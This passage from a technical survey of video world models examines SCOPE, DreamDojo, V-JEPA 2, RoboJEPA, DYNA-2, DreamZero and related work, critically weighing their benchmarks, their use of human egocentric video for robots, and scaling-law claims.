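*SCOPE* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends control beyond movement to actions such as firing, reloading and jumping. Its model for first-person shooters, built on the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, takes input from two joysticks and six buttons. The labelled training set is again small, with 69,000 five-second clips from seven games, or about 96 hours. Most of the clips come from NitroGen, whose labels are inputs read from controller overlays.

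SCOPE lets each position in the picture respond separately to a button press. Firing can then light up the gun without changing the sky, while moving the joystick shifts the whole view.

The team also prepared the data to make commands transferable. The same push of the stick turns the view 10 degrees in Halo and 30 degrees in Call of Duty, so they rescaled the inputs until equal values moved the view by similar amounts. They kept clips in which the action had little to do with the scene, such as firing at an empty sky, so that the model could not guess the action from the surroundings. They also removed clips in which the player mostly stood still, so SCOPE may handle inactivity poorly.

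For the test, an image generator produced first-person scenes in styles absent from the training games, including cooperative adventures and mythological action. Each model generated 50 videos for each of eight tasks. Google's Gemini judged whether each video showed the required action, and people checked its judgments. SCOPE succeeded in 71.5% of its videos and LingBot-World in 38.3%.

| Type of task | SCOPE | LingBot-World |
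|---|---|---|
| Firing, or aiming through the gun's scope | 92% | 78% |
| Two actions together, such as moving and firing | 75% | 29% |
| Affecting an object, a character or the surroundings | 54% | 21% |

SCOPE's score is decent evidence that shooter controls can work in unfamiliar styles. Its margin over LingBot-World is much less reliable, because Tong and colleagues designed the test themselves and most of the tasks involve the shooter actions that SCOPE trained on. SCOPE also received its normal controller inputs, while its competitors received descriptions of those inputs written by Gemini. Matrix-Game 3.0 completed only 0.5% of the tasks and HY-World 1.5 only 8.0%, yet both scored about 90 out of 100 for following movement commands on WorldRoamBench. The new test must therefore partly measure how well models handle unfamiliar tasks and inputs.

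The team did run one comparison with equal inputs. They trained a version of SCOPE that applies every action to the whole picture, and it responded much less to commands. This supports their design, but they tested this version on the familiar games and not on the invented scenes.

Their claim that performance rises steadily with more data and more games conflicts with their figures. FVD (lower is better) was 478 with 1,000 clips from one game, 1,018 with 10,000 clips from three, and 690 with the full set of about 65,600 training clips from seven. If all the models were tested on the same clips, the smallest dataset gave the best score, but if the test clips changed with the training games, the scores are not comparable.

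Performance in the invented scenes also depended on what an action had to change. SCOPE produced the right effect on the surroundings in 62% of videos, but on an object in only 46%. Tong and colleagues report that the model handles fire, smoke and lighting better than objects that bend or break, which they attribute to the base model being better at texture than shape. For a robot, an object's shape and movement usually matter more than its texture.

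## From human video to robot prediction

Egocentric video shows objects moving and changing shape in far more variety than robot recordings do, because people squeeze, fold, pour and drop almost everything a household robot might touch. Gao and colleagues built DreamDojo, Nvidia's robot world model, on the premise that the physics of an interaction is largely the same for people and robots, even though their bodies differ. A sponge, for example, flattens in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper presses on it.

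A simple formula separates what might carry over from what cannot. Let $m$ be the motion of the hand or gripper. Then, approximately,

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,a_t)\approx\sum_m p(m\mid o_t,a_t)\;p(o_{t+1}\mid o_t,m)$$

The first factor describes how a command moves a particular body, and a model has to learn it from recordings of that body. The second describes how the motion changes the scene, and human video contains many examples of this. The approximation is weakest at the moment of contact, since soft fingers wrap around a cup that a rigid gripper touches at only two points.

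### What stands in the way

People and robots also differ in how they approach a task. In *EGOWAM*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied these differences on a two-armed robot after removing as many as they could. They described every action with 14 numbers giving the position, orientation and grip of each hand. They also corrected for the person's head movement and matched one second of human motion to 1.5 seconds of the robot's, because the robot was slower.

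One remaining difference was that people tended to hold a cup from the side, while the gripper took it from the front. A controller trained to imitate both people and the robot learned human-like motions that the robot could not execute. On two of three tasks, placing a cup on a saucer and folding a T-shirt, it did worse than a controller trained on robot recordings alone. *AtomEgo* (2026) warns that mixing data from incompatible bodies and action formats can cause the same problem, known as negative transfer.

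Li and colleagues then trained the network to predict the future scene as well as the action, varying only the form of the scene prediction. Predicting compressed pixels helped little. Predicting features from DINO, a pretrained image network, improved results with unfamiliar objects and scenes by up to four times. Predicting the 3D motion of points in the scene worked best in familiar conditions, with gains of 20% to 30%. Pixels probably helped less because they show the human hand, which looks nothing like a gripper, whereas a cup that moves 10 centimetres to the right has the same 3D motion in human and robot footage.

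These results come from 1,800 attempts on a real robot, so they are strong evidence that the form of the prediction matters. But they measure a controller's success, which is only indirect evidence about an interactive world model. The controllers also learned no new skills from the human footage. For example, one that could fold T-shirts did not learn to fold shorts.

Viewpoint is another obstacle, because many robots have cameras on their wrists and most egocentric video comes from the head. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) presents a world-action model, which predicts both future video and the robot's actions. The model is pretrained on 50,000 hours of head-camera video, then trained on human recordings from one head camera and two wrist cameras. *AnyWorld* (2026) separates an interaction into the action, the camera's path, the body and the starting scene, then generates the same interaction with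 a robot's body and camera. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) changes the training task instead. Its model learns to predict one person's demonstration from another's, so that it cannot rely on details of one body or one kitchen.

### How DreamDojo learns

DreamDojo, released in February 2026, has versions with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both start from the base video model Cosmos-Predict2.5 and train in three stages.

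In the first stage, the model learns from 44,711 hours of human video, nearly all of it from the crowdsourced collection DreamDojo-HV. Most of this footage has no record of hand movement, so a separate 700-million-parameter network infers a latent action of 32 numbers from each pair of frames. Gao and colleagues preferred this to hand-pose estimation software, which works poorly when an object hides the fingers and ignores arm movement and walking. They trained the latent-action network on both human video and robot recordings, including footage of the same robot they later used for testing.

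A small network converts each latent action into a signal that adjusts every block of the video model. The small network's last layer starts at zero, so the latent actions have no effect at first and training begins with the base model's abilities intact. This stage ran for 140,000 steps of 1,024 clips each on 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

The second stage adapts the model to one robot. A robot's commands have a different length and meaning from the latent actions, so the first layer of the small network is useless for them. The team replaces that layer with a new, untrained one, keeps everything else, and trains the whole model on recordings of the robot. In terms of the formula above, this replaces what the model learned about moving a body. The team hopes the model keeps what it learned about objects, but did not study in depth how much it keeps.

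DreamDojo expresses each action command relative to the robot's pose at the start of a four-step chunk, and it gives each video latent only its own four commands instead of the whole sequence. On a test of unusual actions, relative commands raised PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 19.448 to 19.482. Giving each latent only its own commands raised it to 20.783. None of these models was pretrained on human video.

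The third stage makes the 2-billion-parameter model fast enough to use live. It cuts denoising steps from 35 to 4, which raises the speed from 2.72 to 10.81 frames per second. The faster model matches the real video somewhat less well in one-minute rollouts. But it can use several earlier frames as context, so it is better at redrawing objects that are hidden and then reappear.

### Six tests on a humanoid robot

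The team ran its main tests on the Fourier GR-1, a humanoid robot. For three of the six test sets, it gathered objects like those in the human videos and had the robot repeat the same interactions. *Ropedia W0* (2026) reuses those three sets for another world model and gives their sizes.

| Test set | What the robot does | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| In-lab | Interactions from the lab recordings made with motion-tracking gloves | 100 |
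| EgoDex | Interactions from the EgoDex collection | 65 |
| DreamDojo-HV | Interactions from the crowdsourced collection | 68 |
| Counterfactual | Actions absent from current robot datasets | – |
| EgoDex-novel | EgoDex test images with edited backgrounds | 25 |
| DreamDojo-HV-novel | DreamDojo-HV test images with edited backgrounds | 25 |

The objects in the first three sets don't appear in the robot training footage, but similar ones appear in the human video. These sets therefore test whether the model can apply what it learned from human video to a robot, not how it handles objects that appear nowhere in its training.

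### Pretraining with and without actions

The team tested whether latent actions help by comparing four ways of preparing the model. One version skipped human video. The others trained for 50,000 steps on the glove recordings or on EgoDex, without actions, with latent actions, or with measured hand movements. All versions then trained for 25,000 steps on the same robot recordings. The table gives PSNR in decibels, where higher is better.

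| Pretraining on human video | In-lab test | EgoDex test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.576 | 19.952 |
| Without actions | 20.797 | 19.924 |
| Latent actions | 20.913 | 20.344 |
| Measured actions | 20.960 | 20.474 |

Latent actions, which need no tracking gloves or headset, achieved 88% of the gain from measured actions on the first test and 75% on the second.

The version without actions is a useful control because it had as much training as the latent-action version. On the In-lab test, it improved about two thirds as much as the latent-action version, so the footage or the extra training accounted for much of that version's gain. On the EgoDex test, it did slightly worse than the model with no human video, so the evidence for latent actions is much stronger there.

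All the differences are small. Even the largest, 0.522 decibels, corresponds to a squared pixel error only about 11% lower. PSNR also averages error over the whole frame, so it gives little weight to the few pixels where a hand touches an object. The survey *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (2026) warns that compressing motion into latent codes can discard fingertip contact, and PSNR could easily miss that loss.

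### Human judgments in unseen scenes

For the two test sets with edited backgrounds, the team relied on its 12 volunteers' judgments. The baseline, Cosmos-Predict2.5, was trained on robot recordings for the same 30,000 steps as DreamDojo but was not pretrained on human video. The table shows how often the volunteers preferred the first model in each pair.

| Comparison | Correct physics | Action following |
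|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B over the baseline | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| DreamDojo 14B over the baseline | 73.5% | 72.6% |
| DreamDojo 14B over DreamDojo 2B | 72.5% | 65.5% |

A result of 50% would mean no preference, so human video made a clear but moderate difference for the smaller model. The larger model's lead over the baseline is probably partly due to its size, because it also beat the smaller DreamDojo, which had trained on the same human video. With only 50 starting images, the exact percentages are uncertain.

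DreamDojo also helped choose between robot controllers on a fruit-packing task with AgiBot robots. Simulated success rates correlated with real ones at 0.995 over 20 arrangements of fruit. In a second experiment, the model predicted the outcomes of actions proposed by five versions of a controller, and a separate network chose the best, which raised success by 17% over the best single version. The team had trained DreamDojo on recordings of the same task, so these results are evidence of accuracy in familiar conditions. The model also tends to overestimate how often controllers succeed and has trouble with uncommon movements such as slapping and fast waving.

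### How much each collection contributed

Gao and colleagues also pretrained the model on one, two and all three human video collections. They conclude that more varied data improves both physics and control, but the DreamDojo-HV test results suggest that the relationship is more complicated. Lower LPIPS scores are better.

| Human video | Hours added | PSNR | Gain from the addition | SSIM | LPIPS |
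|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.274 | – | 0.754 | 0.236 |
| Glove recordings | 55 | 18.621 | 0.347 | 0.754 | 0.233 |
| With EgoDex | 829 | 18.706 | 0.085 | 0.762 | 0.230 |
| With DreamDojo-HV | 43,827 | 18.724 | 0.018 | 0.759 | 0.232 |

The first 55 hours produced 77% of the total gain in PSNR, and the last 43,827 hours produced 4%. Over those last hours, squared pixel error fell by about 0.4%, while SSIM and LPIPS became slightly worse. With so few test clips and no error bars, this isn't a measurable improvement.

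DreamDojo-HV raised PSNR by more on the other tests (0.044 on In-lab, 0.080 on EgoDex and 0.055 on the counterfactual set), so it helped least on the test designed to resemble it. If the main benefit came from learning about particular objects, it would more likely have helped most on that test.

But the experiment was a poor test of a large collection. Every version trained for 50,000 steps, however much footage was available, and drew equally from each collection. In the last run, DreamDojo-HV supplied only a third of the clips. The number of hours this represents depends on the batch size and clip length. With 1,024 clips per step, as in the final models, and 13 frames at about 10 frames per second, the total is

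$$\frac{50{,}000\times 1{,}024\times 1.3\text{ s}}{3\times 3{,}600\text{ s}}\approx 6{,}200\text{ hours}$$

By this estimate, training covered at most 14% of DreamDojo-HV but went through the glove recordings more than 100 times. Adding the large collection also left less training time for the two smaller ones, which match the lab more closely.

The order also matters because DreamDojo-HV was added last, when the model had already learned whatever the collections have in common. A run on DreamDojo-HV alone might have achieved most of the gain. At this training length, 55 hours of well-matched footage were enough for most of the improvement. The experiment does not show that the other 43,827 hours are worthless, or what they would add in a longer run. It is also not good evidence for the paper's broader claim about variety, because the gains from adding the most varied collection are so small.

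The final models are a closer test of the full collection. By the same estimate, 140,000 steps with most clips from DreamDojo-HV amount to almost one complete pass through it. The 2-billion-parameter version reached a PSNR of 18.813 on the DreamDojo-HV test, 0.089 above the shorter run. However, its SSIM fell to 0.747 and its LPIPS rose to 0.238, both worse than with no human video. The volunteers still preferred this model in new scenes, so either the automatic measures don't capture something people notice or the benefit is larger when the background changes.

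One result from the experiments on action input also calls for caution. A model with no human video and 30,000 steps of robot training scored 20.980 on the counterfactual test, while the version with all three human collections and 25,000 steps of robot training scored 20.852. Other settings may have differed, but the comparison suggests that a modest change in robot training can matter as much as the choice of human footage.

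### Human video against robot recordings

Unlike DreamDojo's experiments, *HumanScale* (Ma et al.) compares human video with an equal amount of robot data. It trains two versions of a world-action model based on the video generator Wan 2.2. One uses 5,000 hours of egocentric video, with actions estimated from the wearer's hands, and the other uses 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot, with exact actions.

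Both models then trained on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks by AgiBot robots. The team measured each model's error in predicting the robot's actions on new recordings of those tasks and on 25 tasks not included in this second stage. The figures for the model without pretraining are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Pretraining | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
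|---|---|---|
| None beyond Wan 2.2 | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On the seen tasks, the two sources were almost equally useful, with human video ahead by 6%. On the unseen tasks, human video gave 20% lower error. Robot data barely helped there, and the error stayed near 0.025 at every amount the team tried. Even 100 hours of human video did better than 5,000 hours of robot recordings.

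Those first 100 hours also account for about half of the total improvement from human video on unseen tasks. The other 4,900 hours account for the rest, so additional video helped much less per hour but still helped. This result is more encouraging for large video collections than DreamDojo's, although this experiment measured predicted actions and DreamDojo's measured predicted pixels.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the variety of human video, and their data supports this explanation but doesn't separate variety from other factors. They chose the human footage for variety, but it also contains more activity per hour. Their 100-hour human set has about 45,000 separate movement sequences, while the robot set has about 8,000. They also kept the 25 test tasks out of the robot pretraining data, but a broad sample of everyday life may well include people doing some of them. A robot collection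 chosen as carefully for variety might have closed part of the gap.

The paper's abstract makes the advantage of human video over robot data look larger than it is. In a passage about comparing the two sources at equal size, it reports a 24% lower error and success rates 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher on a real robot. In the body of the paper, those figures come from a comparison with a model that was not pretrained on either source. With familiar objects, the model pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts and the unpretrained model in 40%. With new objects, the rates were 90% and 0%. These are impressive results for human video, but the robot test did not include the model pretrained on robot data.

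*EWAM* (2026) compares a model pretrained on human video with one pretrained on robot data. After identical further training on a mix of robot and human demonstrations, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 60% of the time on a real robot, and the other 40%. On 50 simulated tasks with a new robot body, pretraining on human video raised success from 36.2% to 66.9% after the same number of robot-training steps. Success rates can still be low on harder tests. The best model in *Ego4WAM* (2026), trained on 15,000 hours of egocentric video and about 100 hours of robot data, succeeded in 14.35% of attempts on the RoboDojo benchmark.

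### Predicting representations instead of pixels

DreamDojo has to generate every visible detail, including many that a robot doesn't need. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta, 2025) instead predicts a representation, which is a list of learned features for each part of the picture, without generating future frames. The model is meant to predict things like the path of a moving object and ignore things like the position of each blade of grass.

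The first stage used more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images, with no actions. The team hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict the features of the hidden parts from the rest:

$$L=\big\lVert P(E(x),\Delta)-\bar E(y)\big\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the video with parts missing, $y$ is the complete video, and $\Delta$ marks the missing positions. $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the predictor. The target comes from $\bar E$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly. Otherwise, the encoder could reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same features.

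The team then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID robot recordings, including failed attempts. Each action is the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over a quarter of a second. To choose an action, the system receives a picture of the goal, with features $z_g$, and searches for the commands whose predicted result is closest:

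$$a^{*}=\arg\min_{a}\big\lVert \hat z(a)-z_g\big\rVert_1$$

It carries out the first command, takes a new picture and searches again.

Assran and colleagues tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in DROID, without collecting any training data there. They compared it with Octo, a controller pretrained on over a million robot recordings and then trained on all of DROID. The table shows averages over ten attempts in each laboratory.

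| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

The team also adapted an early Cosmos model, which predicts video, to the same robot data. In one laboratory, it reached positions in 80% of attempts but never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 placed the cup 80% of the time and the box 50%. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and evaluated ten times as many candidates, so it was about 150 times faster per candidate. This is strong evidence that predicting representations is more practical for planning than predicting video, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from speed and how much from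 better predictions.

The robot also had help in these tests that it would lack in a home. For pick-and-place, the system received pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. The model had to infer the directions of movement from a single camera view, which often did not show the robot's base, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. The results show transfer to new laboratories, but they don't test transfer to other types of arm, because the arm was the same type as in DROID.

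It is also unclear how much the robot gained from a million hours of video. The team used recognition tasks to measure the benefit of more footage, and going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy by one percentage point. As in DreamDojo, small collections had a large influence. Kinetics, which contains 614 hours of human actions, supplied the same share of training samples as 1.6 million hours of general YouTube video.

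### Successors to V-JEPA 2

*V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) revised the encoder to produce more detailed features for each part of the picture. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) froze that encoder and trained a much larger predictor, with up to 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Each kind of robot and action format has its own small input layer, and the rest of the network is shared. RoboJEPA trains all these input layers together, whereas DreamDojo replaces its input layer for each new robot.

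The researchers tested RoboJEPA on a real arm with only a picture of the final goal, which is harder than the earlier test with intermediate pictures. They also ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot controller that follows text instructions.

| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
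| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The models received their goals in different forms, so Zholus and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suspect that $\pi_{0.5}$ failed at lifting partly because the word "lift" is rare in its DROID training data. RoboJEPA's results show that a world model can plan a whole task from one picture, though RoboJEPA failed at pick-and-place almost three times out of four.

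Dividing the scene into objects may help further. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) gives each object its own set of features, so the predictor can track a cup separately from the table. In the paper's robot-arm planning tests, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 86.1% of attempts, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Giving V-JEPA 2.1 Slot-JEPA's predictor raised its score to 58.3%, so the object features account for only part of the improvement.

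In V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA, human video trains only the encoder, and the part that predicts the effects of actions learns only from robot data. *FRAPPE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human video more directly, training a robot controller to predict the features of future frames as well as its own actions. Human clips contain no robot actions, but they can still train the controller to predict the future-frame features. With very few robot demonstrations, adding human video improved performance by 10% to 15%.

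## How results change with more hours, larger models and more varied data

A developer deciding whether to collect another 10,000 hours of footage needs to estimate how much the extra footage would improve the model. Developers usually do this by training several models on increasing amounts of data, fitting a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extending the curve to larger amounts.

### Two curves and how researchers fit them

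The simplest scaling law is a power law:

$$E(D)=aD^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the error on held-out data, $D$ is the amount of training data, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Ten times the data multiplies the error by $10^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.5, the error falls by 68%, and if $b$ is 0.1, it falls by 21%. Taking logarithms gives $\log E=\log a-b\log D$, which is a straight line in $\log D$, so linear regression can estimate both constants.

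A pure power law predicts that error eventually approaches zero. This can't be right for a world model, because no amount of footage reveals which way an opponent will turn. The saturating form adds a limit. For a score where higher is better, it is

$$S(D)=S_\infty-cD^{-\alpha}$$

where $S_\infty$ is the score with unlimited data and $cD^{-\alpha}$ is the remaining gap. The equivalent for a loss is $L(x)=L_0+Ax^{-\alpha}$. Taking logarithms does not straighten this curve unless the limit is known, so software searches for all three constants at once, minimising the squared distance to the measured points.

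Extending either curve beyond the range researchers have tested is risky, because the two forms can look almost identical within that range and their predictions differ most for larger amounts of data. The constants also depend on the architecture, the training settings and the test clips, so a law fitted on familiar kitchens is a poor guide to performance in a factory.

"More data" can mean more unique hours of footage or more training exposure, which is the number of clips the model processes in training, including repeats. Training computation grows roughly with exposure multiplied by model size, so an experiment that adds footage and trains for longer changes both data and computation.

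### Early laws from game footage

In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) fitted early scaling laws for world models using 8.6 years (about 75,000 hours) of human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. They converted each frame into tokens and trained networks of many sizes to predict the next frame's tokens from earlier frames and controller inputs. They never repeated footage in training, so data and computation rose together.

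One of their formulas combines model size $N$ and data $D$:

$$L(N,D)=L_0+\frac{N_c}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{D_c}{D^{\beta}}$$

Training takes about $C=6ND$ operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to process less data. The model size that minimises the loss under this constraint grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

The best balance between model size and data depended on how much the tokens compressed the image. With 256 tokens per frame, the best use of ten times the computation was a model 3.1 times as large and 3.2 times as much data. With 540 tokens per frame, it was a model 4.2 times as large and 2.3 times as much data.

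The 540-token results also show the risk of extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues estimated in two ways how the optimal model size grows with compute. Fitting a line through the most efficient models gave an exponent of 0.62, while fitting the formula above to all the training curves gave 0.78. With 100 times as much compute, the optimal model would be 17 times as large under the first estimate and 36 times as large under the second. They prefer the first method because it assumes less about the shape of the curves.

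Lower loss was correlated with better generated video (coefficients around 0.8). But the main results come from a single game, so they don't show how a model would improve on games outside its training data.

### 5,500 hours of driving

Driving footage is expensive to record and subject to privacy law, so developers often have to work with a fixed collection. In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied one that covers 28 countries. They carried out more than 200 training runs on models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Each model started from scratch and learned to generate a 2.5-second clip from its first frame. At an exposure of 10 million clips, the validation loss followed

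$$L(N)=0.0595+0.1041\,N^{-0.2125}$$

with $N$ in millions of parameters.

A similar law for computation predicted that a 9-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 0.0753. It reached 0.0781, so the prediction was off by 3.6%. This is a good result for a model eight times larger than any used in the fit, but a forecast of no improvement on the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss of 0.0828 would have been off by only 6%. The larger model achieved 63% of the predicted improvement over the smaller one. Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the lower learning rate they needed to keep training stable.

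They also conclude that loss improves much faster with exposure than with model size, because the exponents are about 0.74 for exposure and 0.21 for model size. But in a saturating law, the exponent describes how quickly the remaining gap closes, and the constant $A$ sets the size of that gap. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model at 10 million clips, their fitted laws predict that doubling the exposure would lower the loss by 0.0019, while doubling the model size would lower it by 0.0032. Both changes require about the same computation, so at that point it is better to enlarge the model.

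Besnier and colleagues also varied only the amount of unique footage, training a 135-million-parameter model on 12.5 million clips drawn from pools of different sizes. Cutting the pool from 5,500 hours to 55 raised the loss from 0.0939 to 0.0980, even though the model processed each clip about 200 times. With 5.5 hours and almost 2,000 repeats, the loss was much higher. In the main runs, which made fewer than five passes through the collection, repeated footage behaved like fresh footage. The team suggests this is because flow matching adds different noise on each pass, but did not test this.

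Training on 99% less footage made the model only 4% worse. But that increase of 0.0041 is almost as large as the 0.0047 gained by moving from 1.1 billion to 9 billion parameters, so repetition on this scale does harm the model, although Besnier and colleagues call it harmless below roughly 200 passes. The smaller pool may also have kept much of the variety, since 55 hours is about 3,300 one-minute videos, which could come from thousands of different roads. The validation clips came from the same mix of countries as the training clips, so the test could not detect whether the model got worse in unfamiliar countries.

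These laws describe video prediction without actions. The team later trained two of the models to follow a car path that they estimated from the video.

| Model | FVD (lower is better) | Average error in the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion parameters | 32.9 | 3.92 m |
| 9 billion parameters | 24.7 | 3.84 m |

The larger model's video was clearly better, but its path was only 2% more accurate. Adding the path input lowered the larger model's path error by 0.18 metres, compared with 0.98 metres for the smaller model. The estimated paths are imperfect, which may hide part of the benefit. Even so, the result suggests that a scaling law for video loss may not reliably predict how well a model follows actions.

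### DYNA-2 and a million hours of human video

The largest reported test of human video comes from Dyna Robotics (2026), a company that sells robots. On 10 August 2026, it announced DYNA-2, a world-action model pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video and no robot data. According to a MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine, the company's technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*, compares models trained on four amounts of footage. Each larger set contains the smaller ones and draws the same proportion of footage from each source, so a change in the mixture can't explain differences between the models.

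The table's two error columns measure predicted actions before any robot training. For the last two columns, Dyna trained each model further on at most 10 hours of robot recordings per task.

| Hours of human video | Error on new human video | Error on robot recordings | Average score on 14 robot tasks | Turning a lockbox key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% |
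| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% |

Dyna fitted a power law to each error:

$$E_{\text{human}}=0.0691\,D^{-0.0184}\qquad\qquad E_{\text{robot}}=0.306\,D^{-0.0713}$$

Ten times the data multiplies the human error by $10^{-0.0184}\approx0.958$, a cut of about 4%, and the robot error by $10^{-0.0713}\approx0.849$, a cut of 15%. By the second law, halving the robot error would take about 17,000 times as much footage.

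The robot error also fell unevenly, by 3% with the first tenfold increase in hours, 29% with the second and 6% with the third. The last 900,000 hours therefore brought less than half the improvement that the law predicts. The company's press release nevertheless describes performance as improving "smoothly and predictably" without reaching a plateau.

Four points are too few to rule out a limit. For the human error, a saturating curve fits the rounded values in the table slightly better than the power law does:

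$$E_{\text{human}}=0.053+0.0088\left(\frac{D}{1{,}000}\right)^{-0.31}$$

A curve with three adjustable constants will usually fit four points well, so a good fit isn't evidence that a limit exists. But at 10 million hours, which Dyna describes as its next goal, the power law predicts a further 4% reduction in error and the saturating curve predicts 1%.

### Why task success can jump

Such small changes in error could still produce the lockbox result if the task has a threshold. Suppose a robot consistently brings a key to a lock 2.05 millimetres off centre, and the lock tolerates 2 millimetres. The robot always fails. Reducing the offset by 4%, to 1.97 millimetres, would let the key go in.

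Long tasks can also magnify improvements. If a task takes 20 movements and each succeeds independently 90% of the time, the robot completes the task in $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ of attempts. If each movement succeeds 97% of the time, the robot completes the task in 54% of attempts.

A jump of this kind is hard to forecast because the average error doesn't show where the threshold is. It is also easy to overinterpret, since a lucky training run could produce the same pattern, and with 14 tasks there are 14 chances for one to jump. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox's rise from 0% to 90% accounts for 6.4 of the 8 points the average gained between 100,000 and a million hours, and the other 13 tasks improved by less than 2 points on average. The model trained on a million hours was the best of the four on only nine tasks.

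### What outsiders can check about DYNA-2

Dyna sells robots that run on its models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In its press release, it emphasises success rising from 20% to between 80% and 90% in high-precision manufacturing. Topic Queue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that this figure is for one task, while the average over 14 tasks is only 53%.

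Dyna also designed, ran and scored the tests, and has not released the model, code or data. Outsiders therefore can't check, for instance, whether the training video contained people doing the test tasks. But 27 of the 39 tasks used to measure the robot error come from a public dataset, so another group with enough human video could repeat part of the experiment. Until someone does, the results are promising but come only from a party with an interest in them, and the trend up to 100,000 hours is better supported than any forecast beyond a million hours.

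Other groups have found similar trends over smaller ranges, and their results make the general direction more credible but cast doubt on the company's claim to the "first true scaling law" in robotics. In February 2026, *EgoScale* (2026) reported a log-linear law for a robot controller pretrained on 20,854 hours of labelled egocentric video. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount, which cannot continue forever because the loss would eventually fall below zero. NVIDIA (2026), which led the work, found that this loss correlated strongly with performance on a real robot. Topic Queue describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com whose robot scores kept rising between about 5,300 and 53,000 hours.

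In one DYNA-2 experiment, Dyna kept the labelled footage at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours without action labels, which trained only the video prediction. The robot error fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human video rose slightly. The extra video therefore seems to have helped the model transfer to a different body, without making it better at predicting people's actions. The benefit was smaller with 250,000 labelled hours, where adding 750,000 hours of video lowered the robot error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

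### Varied and repetitive footage at equal hours

Collecting more hours usually brings in more places, objects and movements, so plotting results against hours doesn't separate the effect of volume from the effect of variety. One way to separate them is to keep the hours fixed and change how varied the data is. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) did this in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world-action model from Nvidia built on the video generator Wan 2.1.

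One version trained on 500 hours of varied robot recordings, and the other on 500 hours containing 70 tasks, each repeated many times with the objects in similar positions. Operators recorded the team's main varied dataset in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and supermarkets. On average, its recordings lasted 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 small tasks.

Both versions trained for 50,000 steps with the same batch size, then attempted simple tasks, such as moving fruit, in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects.

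| Model size | Training footage | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Repetitive | 33% ± 4.2 |
| 14 billion parameters | Varied | 50% ± 6.3 |
| 5 billion parameters | Varied | 21% ± 4.2 |

The 17-point difference between the two kinds of footage is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Ye and colleagues suggest that the base model can already generate video and mainly has to learn from the robot data which action produces which change. Varied recordings contain more combinations of situation and action, which fits the earlier finding that models need examples of different actions in similar situations.

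The effect of model size is larger and statistically clearer. The 5-billion-parameter model often generated unrealistic video, which led to wrong actions. However, the larger model also used more computation and started from a different base model, so the improvement did not come from parameter count alone.

Longer training probably helped too. The main DreamZero model processed eight times as many samples from the varied dataset and averaged 62.2% on ten tasks, including harder ones such as folding shirts.

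Choosing relevant footage may matter even more than general variety. The team recorded 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks that were missing from the robot data. Further training on this video mixed with the original robot data raised progress on those tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%. The result is only suggestive, because the standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points and the model also received extra training.

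### Robot play and new objects

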